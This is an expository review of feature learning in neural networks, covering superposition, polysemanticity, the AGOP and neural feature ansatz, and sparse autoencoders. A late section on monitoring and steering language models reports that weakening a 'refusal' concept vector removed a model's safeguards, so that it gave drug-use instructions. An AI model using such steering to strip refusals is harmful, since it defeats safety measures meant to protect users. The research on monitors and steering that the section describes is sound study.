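*Fundamental Limits of Two-layer Autoencoders, and Achieving Them with Gradient Methods* (2022) proves that gradient flow reaches a global minimum when the encoder and decoder share their weights. But the loss in that theorem depends only on the angles between the neurons' weight vectors, so it treats all input directions alike. The theorem therefore can't show how gradient flow would distribute sparse features among neurons.

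The best evidence about training is numerical. In *The Persian Rug*, Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger (2024) trained large versions of the toy model on interchangeable features, all equally common and important. Every feature ended up with nearly the same bias and the same weight from its input to its own output. The interference from all other features added up to something close to Gaussian noise. Cowsik and colleagues then constructed weights of this form that minimize the noise, and the trained networks matched the loss of the constructed weights. This suggests that training finds the best solution of this symmetric kind, but it doesn't prove convergence. The result also means that the small overlaps between particular pairs of interchangeable features have no meaning.

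Gradient descent finds the best arrangement of features less reliably in small networks. With five features in two dimensions, Elhage and colleagues found that it often got stuck in a worse arrangement, such as a pentagon when two opposite pairs would have given a lower loss. They had to train each network several times and keep the best result. Training was already much easier in three dimensions.

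Superposition can also change the order in which a network learns features. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) compares networks with and without a random embedding that forces features to share dimensions. The networks without the embedding learned features in order of importance, while in those with it, the errors on all features fell together and the total loss was lower in the middle of training. However, the limited number of dimensions leaves a permanent error in the networks with the embedding.

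### Interference and adversarial examples

In a network without superposition, the combined weights from the inputs to the first output are (1, 0, 0, 0, …). With superposition, they are more like (1, ε, −ε, ε, …), and an attacker can exploit all the small terms at once, as with a dense mixture. Elhage and colleagues found that the toy model's vulnerability to small attacks more than tripled as superposition formed and closely followed the number of features per dimension.

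The original experiment varied the amount of superposition by changing the sparsity of the data, but sparsity could affect vulnerability by itself. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) repeats the experiment with stronger attacks and finds the same overall increase in vulnerability, but with a marked dip where the features form opposite pairs. Sparsity alone wouldn't explain this dip, but the geometry might, because a feature in an opposite pair overlaps with only one other feature, which leaves an attacker little interference to combine.

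Since dense mixtures form even without superposition, vulnerability to attack is not enough to show that a network has run out of dimensions.

### Sharing a neuron by accident

The model in *Incidental polysemanticity*, the preliminary report of Lecomte and colleagues, has at least as many hidden units as features. It is an autoencoder with n features, m hidden units and output ReLU(WWᵀx). The same weights encode and decode, and there are no biases. Each input contains exactly one feature, with value 1. The row Wᵢ describes how strongly feature i activates each hidden unit. The training loss is

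Σᵢ [ (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ ReLU(Wᵢ · Wⱼ)² + λ‖Wᵢ‖₁ ],

where ‖Wᵢ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. The first term pushes each feature's encoding towards length one, the second penalises positive interference, and the third, called an L1 penalty, favours encodings that use few units.

The L1 penalty also makes individual units meaningful, since without it the hidden layer could again be rotated freely. The penalty pulls all nonzero weights towards zero at the same rate, while the first term makes them grow in proportion to their size. Small weights therefore shrink to zero while large ones grow, and each feature ends up in a single unit, usually the one it overlapped with most at the start.

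In this model, units compete for each feature, but nothing forces two features onto different units. If two features share a unit and their weights have opposite signs, say +1 for feature i and −1 for feature j, the ReLU at the output separates them perfectly, as in the example with two features in one dimension. The loss is then the same as if each feature had its own unit, so moving them to different units would not reduce it. If the signs are the same, each feature produces a false reading of the other. Both weights then shrink, and at least one of the features usually has to move to another unit.

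The expected number of collisions follows from a short calculation. Whichever unit is largest for feature i, the chance that the same unit is largest for feature j is 1/m. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, so the expected number of colliding pairs is

n(n − 1) / 2m.

For 100 features and 1,000 units, this is 4,950/1,000, or about 5 pairs. Half of these pairs should have opposite signs, which leaves between two and three polysemantic units at the end of training, even though at least 900 units are unused.

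Lecomte and colleagues trained networks with 256 features and 256 to 4,096 units. The formula for opposite-signed pairs, roughly n²/4m, predicts about 64 polysemantic units in the narrowest network and 4 in the widest. The observed counts followed this trend, and the factor of 1/4 was fairly accurate.

Widening the layer is therefore an inefficient way to remove accidental pairs. With 10,000 features, 10,000 units are enough to make superposition unnecessary, but the formula still predicts about 2,500 accidental pairs. Reducing that to one pair would take about 25 million units.

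In the later paper, Lecomte and colleagues show that noise in the network, like the L1 penalty, can lead to incidental polysemanticity. Allen-Zhu and Li's theorem also allows similar accidents, because it guarantees each feature its own neuron but doesn't prevent other neurons from responding to several features.

A larger difference from ordinary networks is that this model's hidden units are linear and can take negative values. A ReLU neuron can't signal two features with opposite signs, because its output is never negative. Two features could still share a ReLU neuron without much harm if they occur in different contexts and other neurons indicate the context. Lecomte and colleagues suggest this possibility, but their counts don't test it.

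### What happens when features occur together

A reader of *Incidental polysemanticity* objected that the result depends on features never occurring together. If each feature appeared independently with some reasonable probability, inputs containing two features that share a neuron would produce errors, which would push training to separate them. The reader expected polysemanticity to fall sharply, perhaps to zero if features were common enough and training long enough. A defender of the paper replied that most unrelated features occur together only very rarely, so the initial competition should usually decide the outcome. Both agreed that someone should measure how the number of shared neurons depends on how often features occur together.

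The reply is plausible for very rare features. In the worked example of sparse coding, each feature appears in 0.28% of inputs, so a given pair occurs together in about eight inputs per million, which would create very little pressure to separate the two features.

In this model, even a stronger pressure might come too late to separate a pair that has already formed. Suppose feature j acquires a small weight ε in an empty unit. The same weight both encodes and decodes the feature, so the benefit on inputs with both features is proportional to ε², while the L1 penalty is proportional to ε. For small enough ε the penalty is larger, so the weight shrinks back to zero. Gradient descent therefore can't leave the shared unit by small steps, even though sharing is no longer the best solution. To prevent the pair from forming, errors on inputs with both features would have to matter early in training,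 while both features still have substantial weights in other units.

Frequent co-occurrence can also have the opposite effect. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) shows that it can make sparse autoencoders merge features, because these networks have to reconstruct their input accurately while using few active units. If two features usually appear together, representing both with one unit keeps fewer units active than using a separate unit for each. This sharing differs from the opposite pairs of Lecomte and colleagues, where one unit indicates either feature but never both. So the effect of co-occurrence on polysemanticity depends on what the loss penalises.

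### Steering training towards monosemantic neurons

If a layer has enough neurons, polysemantic and monosemantic solutions may have the same loss, and one could try to steer training towards the monosemantic ones. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) tried this in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, using 512 features that a random projection compressed into 64 input dimensions. The network had to recover the roughly eight features present in each input. The inputs were in superposition, but the hidden layer had 1,024 ReLU neurons, or two for every feature.

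Jermyn and colleagues presented each feature alone and counted a neuron as monosemantic if one feature accounted for more than 99.9% of its total response. Networks trained with different learning rates reached the same loss but had very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. At the highest learning rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron, five had two, and the other four had nearly monosemantic neurons. At low learning rates, many neurons responded to a large fraction of the features.

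The monosemantic neurons had clearly negative biases, while the polysemantic ones had positive biases. Jermyn and colleagues therefore shifted all the initial biases by −1. At first no neuron fired, so there was no gradient to learn from. They applied a small weight decay to the biases alone, which slowly moved the biases towards zero until some neurons began to fire, and switched it off for the second half of training. Networks at all the learning rates they compared then became highly monosemantic, with a slightly lower loss than before.

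A likely explanation is that the high starting threshold selects features in the same way as for Allen-Zhu and Li's lucky neurons. The learning rate's effect also fits Ahn and colleagues' finding that large steps push biases down, although Jermyn and colleagues didn't test that mechanism.

The method has limits. Even the most monosemantic networks kept about 64 neurons that responded to most features and together computed a rough linear reconstruction. In a second task, where the network had to compute the absolute value of each feature, the shifted biases worked reliably only with a high learning rate or little weight decay. More monosemantic networks also had a lower loss in that task, so the solutions were no longer equally good. When features were so common that a typical input contained more than 64 of them, the number of input dimensions, the neurons became more polysemantic again.

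When some features were much rarer than others, the number of monosemantic neurons kept rising well after the loss had levelled off. The network was still learning rare features, each of which had little effect on the loss. Someone who stopped training when the loss levelled off would find more polysemantic neurons and might wrongly attribute them to a lack of capacity.

Input noise also leads to negative biases. In *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) trained autoencoders with one hidden layer to reconstruct clean CIFAR-10 images from noisy ones. A ReLU neuron passes noise to the output when active and blocks it when its input is far below the threshold. Training therefore favours neurons that are off for most images and strongly active for a few. It also favours neurons with dissimilar weights, because the noise in similar neurons adds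 up.

With more noise, the biases became more negative and fewer neurons fired on each image, although every neuron still fired on some images. Many neurons in the networks trained on pixels came to detect edges. The sparse activity remained after Bricken and colleagues removed the noise, and final performance suffered only at the highest noise levels.

They suggest that noisy training might reduce polysemanticity, but they didn't measure this, and there is reason for caution. Pressure towards sparse activity makes each feature use fewer neurons, but it doesn't by itself prevent two features from using the same one. In the model of Lecomte and colleagues, this pressure causes such collisions.

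### Telling the two causes apart

A single neuron's responses aren't enough to tell why it responds to several features. Two features often get opposite directions when dimensions are scarce, but the same arrangement also arises by accident when dimensions are plentiful. Shi and colleagues point out that evidence for superposition has to come from the whole layer, by recovering more features from it than it has dimensions. This only takes counting in toy models, but nobody has a complete list of the features in a real network. Spare width in a real network also doesn't prove that the sharing is accidental.

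Training wider versions of the same network would give better evidence. If superposition is the cause and the number of features is fixed, sharing should become unnecessary once there is a neuron for every feature. If sharing is accidental, the number of shared neurons should only halve each time the width doubles. But a wider network trained on real data may also learn features that the narrower one ignored, which would fill the new dimensions.

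One could also split a shared neuron. Lecomte and colleagues propose copying it, halving the outgoing weights of both copies, adding a little noise to their incoming weights and training a little longer, in the hope that each copy will take over one feature. If each feature were assigned to a copy at random, about half the pairs would separate in each round. The change in loss could then indicate why the features shared a neuron. The extra neuron should lower the loss if dimensions are scarce, but should leave it almost unchanged if the sharing was accidental.

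Another test is to retrain the network from new random weights. In the model of Lecomte and colleagues, the chance that a particular pair of features shares a unit again is about 1/(2m), where m is the number of units, or one in 2,000 for 1,000 units. If the same unrelated features share neurons in many training runs, chance is an unlikely explanation. Superposition can produce such repetition because correlations in the data influence which features share a dimension. But different pairings in each run don't rule out superposition, which also produces them when features are interchangeable.

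*Signal in the Noise* uses sparse autoencoders to find pairs of features that interfere with each other despite having unrelated meanings, and reports patterns of interference common to two small language models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2-Small. This suggests that at least part of the interference has a systematic cause. It doesn't show how much of the polysemanticity in either model is accidental, and *Incidental polysemanticity* leaves that question open for real networks in general.

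Some apparent polysemanticity may have neither cause. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) finds that measures of superposition in language models conflate shared meanings with shared word forms. A neuron that fires for both river banks and savings banks may be detecting the word "bank" rather than two unrelated concepts.

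## Input directions a trained network relies on

When a neuron responds to several features, or a feature is spread across several neurons, a single weight vector is a poor guide to what the network has learned. An alternative is to identify the input directions that a whole layer responds to, regardless of how they are distributed across its neurons.

### Two matrices

Stack the weight vectors of a layer's m neurons as the rows of a matrix W. The neural feature matrix is WᵀW, which has one row and one column for each input coordinate. For any unit vector u,

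uᵀWᵀWu = ⟨w₁, u⟩² + … + ⟨wₘ, u⟩²,

so the matrix records how much a move along u changes all the neurons' inner products together.

The average gradient outer product (AGOP) starts from the network's output instead. The gradient ∇f(x) lists how fast the output changes with each input coordinate at x. Over n training inputs,

AGOP = (1/n) Σ ∇f(xₗ) ∇f(xₗ)ᵀ,

and uᵀ AGOP u is the average squared slope of the output along u. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is the direction in which small changes to the input affect the output most. This calculation needs only the function f, so it also works for models that have no neurons.

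A network with five inputs might compute f(x) = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂), which uses only two of them. In both WᵀW and the AGOP, every entry that involves x₃, x₄ or x₅ is zero. For x₁ and x₂, WᵀW has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). The slope along x₁ is 1 when x₁ is positive and 0 otherwise, and the same holds for x₂. If each input is independently positive half the time, each slope is 1 half the time and both are 1 a quarter of the time, so the AGOP has the rows (1/2, 1/4) and (1/4, 1/2).

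WᵀW and the AGOP span the same plane, but only WᵀW weights all directions in it equally. In that plane, the AGOP has eigenvectors along x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, neither of which is a direction that a neuron detects. Their eigenvalues are 3/4 and 1/4, respectively, and they differ because the neurons' effects add up when both are active.

### The neural feature ansatz

In *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022) proposed that training makes the two matrices proportional in every layer, with the AGOP taken with respect to that layer's input. They called this the neural feature ansatz. An ansatz is an assumed form that is then tested. Later versions raise the AGOP to a power, often 1/2.

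In four networks that classified photographs of faces, for example by whether the person was smiling or wore a necktie, the correlation in the first layer was between 0.970 and 0.998. Radhakrishnan and colleagues also trained networks with five hidden layers on 121 tabular classification tasks, where the median correlation was above 0.85. For these tasks, they started the first layer near zero and subtracted the starting weights before computing WᵀW, so the median is based on how the weights changed during training.

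The two matrices can be similar without any learning, so these numbers should be compared with a baseline. In the five-input example, the cosine similarity is 0.89 even though the matrices aren't proportional. *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (Tansley, Massart and Cartis, 2025) reports a network with five linear layers whose cosine similarity, with the AGOP raised to the power 1/5, was 0.915 before training and 1.000 afterwards. For the tabular tasks, Radhakrishnan and colleagues found that the trained matrix consistently resembled the AGOP more than it resembled its own starting value.

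The matrices can show that a network relies on the wrong features. One network detected lipstick in photographs with 90.8% accuracy, but both matrices gave most weight to the eyes. When Radhakrishnan and colleagues replaced everyone's lips with those of one person, accuracy fell by only 3.7 percentage points. Replacing the eye region that the AGOP marked lowered it by 27.2 points. In another test, they added a small star, coloured according to the class, to the corner of pictures of trucks and planes, and the network relied on the star alone.

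They also used the AGOP to learn features without a neural network. Kernel regression predicts an input's label from its similarity to the training inputs, using a fixed measure of similarity. Their recursive feature machine (RFM) fits such a model, computes its AGOP, uses it to give important directions more weight in the similarity measure, and repeats. On 12 face classification tasks, the RFM's leading direction had a correlation above 0.99 with the leading direction of a trained network's first layer. Since an RFM has no neurons, the data and the task must largely determine this direction.

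### Why the matrices align

Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala (2024), in *Feature learning as alignment*, start from an exact identity. Let g be the vector that lists how fast the output changes with each neuron's inner product. The chain rule gives ∇f(x) = Wᵀg, so

AGOP = WᵀKW,

where K is the average of ggᵀ over the training inputs. If K were the identity matrix, the AGOP would simply equal WᵀW. In trained networks it can be very different. Beaglehole and colleagues trained a network on a sum of products of neighbouring coordinates, x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + … + x₅x₁. The eigenvalues of K were extremely unequal, with a standard deviation 5.9 times their mean, but WᵀW and the AGOP still had a correlation of 0.93. Replacing K with a matrix that had the same eigenvalues and random eigenvectors reduced this to 0.53. The match therefore depends on how W and K line up.

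Gradient descent lines them up because the same vectors g appear in both. With a single training example x, a step changes W by a multiple of gxᵀ. Write this change as D = c·gxᵀ. Then

DᵀD = c²‖g‖² xxᵀ and DᵀKD = c²‖g‖⁴ xxᵀ,

which are exactly proportional. With n examples, let X have the inputs as its rows, let E be the diagonal matrix of the errors, and let G hold the inner products between the examples' vectors g. Early in training, the two matrices for the weight changes are, up to constants,

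XᵀEGEX and XᵀEG²EX.

They differ by one power of G. Since G and G² have the same eigenvectors, the results are often similar.

Beaglehole and colleagues found that this correlation between the changes was close to 1 early in training for several architectures, including a convolutional image classifier and a small GPT-style language model. As the changes grew larger than the starting weights, the correlation for the full weights usually rose to a similar level.

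They prove that the early correlation approaches 1 for an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, inputs spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, and a target with a linear part. In that setting all the entries of G are nearly equal, so one direction dominates both matrices, the average of label times input that a first gradient step adds. The theorem therefore doesn't explain agreement on several directions or at the end of training. Alignment can also fail early in training. Beaglehole and colleagues constructed datasets that disrupt it and used their theory to predict the resulting correlations accurately.

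### Proofs and counterexamples

The ansatz holds exactly for some linear networks. Suppose f(x) = W₂W₁x, and the layers are balanced, meaning that W₁W₁ᵀ = W₂ᵀW₂. Then

AGOP = W₁ᵀW₂ᵀW₂W₁ = W₁ᵀW₁W₁ᵀW₁ = (W₁ᵀW₁)²,

so W₁ᵀW₁ is the square root of the AGOP. Tansley and colleagues extend this to L layers, where the power is 1/L. Gradient flow preserves balance if the layers start balanced, and weight decay makes them balanced eventually if they don't.

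Because of this power, the weights can make a deep network's reliance on its inputs look much more equal than it is. For example, if the output of a balanced five-layer linear network has an average squared slope 32 times larger along one direction than another, the first layer shows only a twofold difference.

The ansatz can fail with ReLU neurons. Tansley and colleagues give the counterexample ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂), where WᵀW is the identity but the AGOP has two unequal eigenvalues, so no positive power of the AGOP is proportional to WᵀW. Adding a third neuron with weights (1, 1) and an output weight of zero makes the two matrices exactly proportional, even though that neuron has no effect on the output.

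Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, derive a relation that must hold whenever training with weight decay has converged. At that point the gradient of the loss cancels the shrinkage, λW + ∂L/∂W = 0, where λ is the strength of the weight decay. Multiplying by Wᵀ and rearranging gives

WᵀW = −(1/(nλ)) Σ (∇ℓₗ) xₗᵀ,

where ∇ℓₗ is the gradient of example l's loss with respect to the layer's input xₗ. An example contributes only if its loss still has a slope. In five-layer networks trained on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, this formula generally matched the final weights better than the AGOP did. It matched them poorly for most of training, though, so it is of little use for following how features develop.

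Boix-Adsera and colleagues also constructed a case where the AGOP misses most of what the weights contain because the relevant inputs are rare. The target is 0.02·x₁x₂ + x₃x₄. Almost every input is (1, 1, 0, 0), and only one in 100,000 is drawn at random from a set in which x₃ and x₄ also vary. The network needs large weights on x₃ and x₄ to fit those few inputs, because the coefficient of x₃x₄ is 50 times that of x₁x₂. But on a typical input the output has no slope along x₃ or x₄. The average squared slope is about 0.0004 along x₁ and 0.000017 along x₃, so the AGOP points almost entirely towards x₁ and x₂. After training, the AGOP's cosine similarity with WᵀW was below 0.068, compared with 0.994 for the convergence formula.

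Any average over inputs gives a rare feature little weight, even in datasets less extreme than this one. If two features have equally strong detectors but one is a thousand times rarer, the rarer one contributes a thousand times less to the average squared slope. A search that keeps only the directions with the largest AGOP eigenvalues would tend to discard the rarer feature, even if the network depends on it completely when it appears.

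Slope is also an imperfect measure of reliance. Tansley and colleagues consider the function x₂ + (1/n)cos(n²x₁). For n = 10, x₁ can shift the output by at most 0.1 in either direction, but the cosine term oscillates so fast that the average squared slope is 50 along x₁ and 1 along x₂. The function x₂ is a close approximation, yet its AGOP is zero along x₁. So two functions can make nearly the same predictions and have very different AGOPs, and a good match between WᵀW and the AGOP is no evidence that a network generalises well.

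### A fixed subspace with arbitrary axes

Let R be a rotation that mixes a layer's neurons, so that RW replaces W. Since RᵀR is the identity,

(RW)ᵀ(RW) = WᵀRᵀRW = WᵀW.

The neural feature matrix is therefore the same for every rotation of the neurons. For example, if two neurons detect x₁ and x₂, rotating them by 45 degrees gives neurons that detect (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₂ − x₁)/√2, which span the same plane. Shi and colleagues use a 45-degree rotation in their example of polysemanticity without superposition.

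In a linear network, the output weights can undo the rotation, so the data can determine the plane but not the neurons' directions within it. In a ReLU network, the rotation can change the function even if the output weights rotate too. For example, ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) is 1 at the input (1, −1), but after both rotations the network computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂), which is 0 there. The original function bends along the lines x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0, and a ReLU neuron without a bias can bend the function only along the line perpendicular to its weight vector. Two such neurons can therefore represent this function only if their weight vectors point along the x₁ and x₂ axes.

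The axes of a ReLU layer are special because inputs fall on both sides of the neurons' thresholds. If biases keep all the neurons active on every input, the layer is linear on the data, and its neurons can be rotated freely as long as the biases still keep them active. Training can also leave the axes arbitrary. In Damian and colleagues' theorem, ReLU neurons take random directions within the relevant subspace. Each neuron's direction affects the function in that case, but many different sets of neurons can fit the target.

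van Meegen and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Coding schemes in neural networks learning classification tasks*, show how much the activation function can matter. They describe a neuron's code as the set of classes that activate it, and compare networks by their kernel, the average product of the neurons' activations on two inputs. The kernel ignores how the neurons share the work. If each class activates one neuron, or if each class activates half of all neurons, the kernel is the same up to scale.

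They analysed very wide networks in the feature-learning regime and found similar kernels but different codes:

| Activation function | What the neurons do |
|---|---|
| Linear | Every neuron responds to all classes, with varying strength |
| Sigmoidal (S-shaped) | Large groups of neurons share the same codes |
| ReLU | A small subset of neurons carries the codes |

In the linear networks, the average prediction was also identical to that of lazy training, despite the hidden layer's strong structure. These results describe typical weights among those that fit the data, with a preference for small weights, rather than the weights gradient descent finds. The codes represent whole classes, which may each contain many features. Still, the results show that one can't tell from a kernel, or from WᵀW, whether a network has a dedicated neuron for anything.

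The eigenvectors of the AGOP don't solve this problem, since they are perpendicular by construction and needn't match the features. Consider the worked example of sparse coding, with 10,000 feature directions, and suppose a network has a pure detector for each one. When the detectors fire exactly when their features are present, WᵀW is proportional to the identity, so no direction stands out. The AGOP's leading eigenvector is the signed sum of all the feature directions, with an eigenvalue of about 0.081, because the active detectors' slopes add up along it. All the other eigenvalues are about 0.0028, and when eigenvalues are equal, any perpendicular axes in that space are equally valid eigenvectors. The AGOP therefore reveals none of the 10,000 features, though the network has a neuron for each. (The cosine similarity between the two matrices is still 0.96.)

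Either directions or neurons can be meaningful when the other is not. The AGOP is most informative when the network relies on a few directions to very different degrees. In experiments by Tansley and colleagues, the target depended on five directions in a 20-dimensional input. The first-layer weights of ReLU networks with two to five layers reflected this five-dimensional structure more accurately with 8,192 examples than with 2,048.

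### When relying on few directions hurts

A network that concentrates on a few input directions has an advantage if the target depends only on those directions. *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks* (Petrini, Vanden-Eijnden and colleagues, 2022) studies what happens when the target depends on other directions too. In the paper's model, inputs lie on a sphere in d dimensions, and the target is a random function that varies equally in all directions. A larger value of the parameter ν means a smoother target. The paper compares feature learning in a two-layer ReLU network with lazy training.

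The test error falls in proportion to n^(−β), where n is the number of examples and

β = min(d + 2, 2ν)/(d − 1) for feature learning,

β = min(2d, 2ν)/(d − 1) for lazy training with the neural tangent kernel.

For rough targets the two rates are equal. For very smooth targets in five dimensions, β is 1.75 with feature learning and 2.5 with lazy training. Ten times as much data therefore reduces the error by a factor of about 56 with feature learning and about 320 with lazy training.

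The difference comes from the bends in the ReLU. With small starting weights or weight decay, the feature-learning network fits n examples using at most about n distinct neuron directions, and its output bends sharply at each neuron's threshold. To represent a smooth function, a network needs neurons spread continuously over all directions, so that their bends average out. Lazy training keeps the random spread of directions the network started with. Petrini and colleagues derived the rates with a partly heuristic argument and checked them in simulations.

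Petrini and colleagues suggest that this explains why, on benchmark image datasets, fully connected networks generalise worse when they learn features than when they are lazy. Stretching or bending a picture slightly rarely changes what it shows, so a good classifier's output should vary smoothly under such deformations. They found that the outputs of lazy networks varied less than those of networks that learned features. This is a correlation, and they call the explanation plausible rather than proven. Their account is compatible with the large drops in performance that Chizat and colleagues saw when they forced image classifiers to be lazy, because those were convolutional networks, whose architecture already suits images.

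Gradient descent may concentrate on a few directions even when the target depends on all of them. A few prominent directions in the weights can therefore be a product of the training method.

### Monitoring and steering language models

*Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) applies the AGOP to activations inside language models. Using prompts with and without a concept, it trains an RFM at each layer to predict the concept from the activations, then takes the leading eigenvector of the RFM's AGOP as the concept vector. An eigenvector's sign is arbitrary, so a later study, *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026), chooses the sign using the vector's correlation with the concept labels. To steer the model, one adds a multiple of the vector to the activations while the model generates text.

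The 2025 monitoring experiments compared several classifiers with asking a model for its judgement. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases found (1 is perfect). The activations came from Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta.

| Method | Harmful content (AgentHarm) | Toxic content (ToxicChat) | Untruthful content (TruthGen) |
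|---|---|---|---|
| RFM, best single layer | 0.850 | 0.686 | 0.909 |
| Linear regression, best single layer | 0.669 | 0.734 | 0.907 |
| RFM, layers combined | 0.833 | 0.751 | 0.898 |
| Linear regression, layers combined | 0.825 | 0.754 | 0.906 |
| Asking Llama | 0.426 | 0.588 | 0.892 |
| Asking GPT-4o | 0.127 | 0.544 | 0.899 |

For two of the three kinds of content, reading the activations worked much better than asking a model. Most of that benefit doesn't depend on the AGOP, since linear regression was about as good once it combined several layers. A classifier built specifically for ToxicChat scored slightly higher on that dataset, at 0.772.

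The choice of method mattered more for steering. With the JavaScript vector, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B rewrote Python programs in JavaScript when the prompt only asked them to restate the program. GPT-4o rated the translations produced with RFM vectors highest overall. Vectors from principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, produced no valid translations. Of 15 top-rated programs checked by hand, 14 ran and passed at least five tests. All the methods did about equally well at translating between human languages.

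Vectors can also represent degrees of a concept. An RFM trained on product reviews rated one to five stars produced a vector that shifted the ratings in generated reviews smoothly between low and high.

According to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements*, the version published in *Science* in February 2026 covered 512 concepts, including fears, moods and locations. Finding a vector took fewer than 500 examples and less than a minute on one graphics processor. Newer and larger models were easier to steer. The technique can also remove safeguards. When the researchers weakened the concept of refusal, a model gave instructions for using cocaine. They could not test closed models such as Claude.

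The AGOP in this method is computed from the RFM, a predictor separate from the language model. It identifies activation directions that help the RFM recognise a concept, but the language model may not use those directions itself. Steering tests causal effects, but only those of the specific change made to the activations. Adding a large vector can alter the output even if the model does not normally rely on that direction, and an altered output does not establish that the direction matches the human concept.

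A direction that detects a class well could also be useless for steering. Suppose one class of activations lies on the line y = 0 and a second on y = 1, and each point (x, 0) in the first class corresponds to (x + 3, 1) in the second. The direction (0, 1) separates the classes perfectly, but turning a point into its counterpart requires adding (3, 1). *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* raises this difficulty and leaves open the question of why one vector so often serves both purposes in language models.

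## Learning rare features with sparse autoencoders

Finding a concept vector takes labelled examples, so the method can find only concepts that somebody has thought of. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a network with one hidden layer that researchers train to reconstruct another network's activations from a few active hidden units, hoping that each unit will correspond to one feature. It can have far more hidden units than the activations have dimensions, so it could in principle separate features that are in superposition.

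But an SAE also learns by gradient descent on sparse data. Its units compete for features much as neurons do, and it can miss rare features for the same reasons.

### The network and its loss

Let x be an activation vector from the network under study. Unit i of the SAE has an encoder vector uᵢ, a bias bᵢ and a decoder vector wᵢ. With a shared offset c, the unit's activity and the SAE's output are

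hᵢ = ReLU(⟨uᵢ, x − c⟩ + bᵢ)

x̂ = c + h₁w₁ + … + hₘwₘ.

The encoder determines when a unit fires, and the decoder determines what the unit then adds to the reconstruction. In the classic version, the loss for one input is

½‖x − x̂‖² + λ(‖w₁‖h₁ + … + ‖wₘ‖hₘ).

The second term is an L1 penalty on activity. It includes the lengths of the decoder vectors because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking the activities and lengthening the vectors. TopK SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the K most active units on each input.

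Suppose a feature of strength s occurs in a fraction p of inputs, is perpendicular to all other features, and has its own unit with a decoder vector of length one. When the feature is present, its part of the loss is ½(s − h)² + λh, which is smallest at h = s − λ. The penalty therefore makes the unit underestimate the feature, and a feature weaker than λ isn't worth representing. Compared with ignoring the feature, having the unit lowers the average loss by

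½p(s − λ)².

If one feature is 1,000 times rarer than another of equal strength, giving it a unit reduces the average loss by only a thousandth as much. When a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has too few units for every feature, it gets the lowest loss by leaving out the rare ones.

### Firing rate and feature frequency

*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a simplified SAE can recover every feature under certain conditions. The proof uses the sparse coding model with no noise, only positive feature strengths, and feature directions that are independent Gaussian random vectors. The n features may outnumber the d dimensions, but any two features must rarely occur together. Among the inputs that contain one, the share that also contain the other must be well below 1/√n, which is 1% for 10,000 features.

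In the analysis, each unit uses the same weight vector, of length one, for encoding and decoding. All biases have the same fixed value, and the SAE's output is so small that the units don't affect each other. A gradient step then adds to a unit's weights a sum of the inputs on which it fires, each scaled by how strongly the unit responds instead of by a label.

To follow feature j, Chen and colleagues split this sum into two parts. If rₗ is the weight of input l and zⱼₗ is the strength of feature j in it, the sum is

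(Σₗ rₗzⱼₗ) Mⱼ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ (Σₗ rₗzᵢₗ) Mᵢ.

The first part turns the unit towards feature j, and the second acts as noise. Let α be the cosine between the unit's weights and Mⱼ, f the feature's frequency and p the fraction of inputs on which the unit fires. Ignoring noise and slowly growing factors, one step gives about

1/α_new = 1 + (p / (d·f)) · (1/α).

A small α therefore grows by a factor of about d·f/p per step. With 1,000 dimensions, a feature that occurs in 0.01% of inputs and a unit that fires on 0.1%, the cosine rises from 0.03, a typical random value, to 0.76 and then to 0.99. If the unit fires on 10% of inputs instead, d·f/p is 1 and the cosine doesn't grow.

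A unit can also fire too rarely. If it fires less often than the feature occurs, it must miss some of the occurrences. Chen and colleagues conclude that p should lie above f and below both d·f and roughly √f. The last limit depends on how the features' strengths vary. With three equally strong features per input, it is f^(2/3), so a feature that occurs in 0.01% of inputs needs a unit that fires on between 0.01% and about 0.2% of them.

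As in Allen-Zhu and Li's theorem, a feature also needs a unit whose starting overlap with it is unusually large. With three equally strong features per input and a firing rate of 1%, the theorem therefore requires about a million units per feature, but in the simulations a few were enough. Chen and colleagues explain that real SAE units do affect each other, so once one unit has learned a feature, the others don't learn it again.

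### Group Bias Adaptation

The features of a language model probably differ widely in frequency, so no single firing rate suits them all. Chen and colleagues therefore divide the units into groups with different target firing rates, a method they call Group Bias Adaptation (GBA). By default, they use ten groups with targets between 0.1% and 10% of inputs.

Gradient descent trains everything except the biases, using only the reconstruction error. Every 50 steps, a separate rule adjusts the biases. If a unit has fired more often than its target, the rule lowers its bias by a fraction of its largest recent response. If the unit has fired on fewer than one input in a million, the rule raises its bias. Otherwise it leaves the bias alone, so the target is an upper limit. Unlike Allen-Zhu and Li's fixed schedule, this rule depends on how often each unit fires.

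In a simulation with 384 features in 100 dimensions, Chen and colleagues made half of the features rarer than the rest. With a single target rate, the SAE recovered significantly fewer of the rarer features once they were less than 0.3 times as common as the others. With groups, it still recovered a good part of them when they were less than a tenth as common. Groups gave no clear advantage when half of the features were weaker instead of rarer.

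They then trained SAEs with about 66,000 units on activations from three layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open language model, using 100 million tokens (word fragments) of code or Wikipedia text. With the same number of active units, GBA reconstructed the activations about as well as TopK and much better than the L1 penalty. The exact targets mattered little as long as the highest one was at least 10%.

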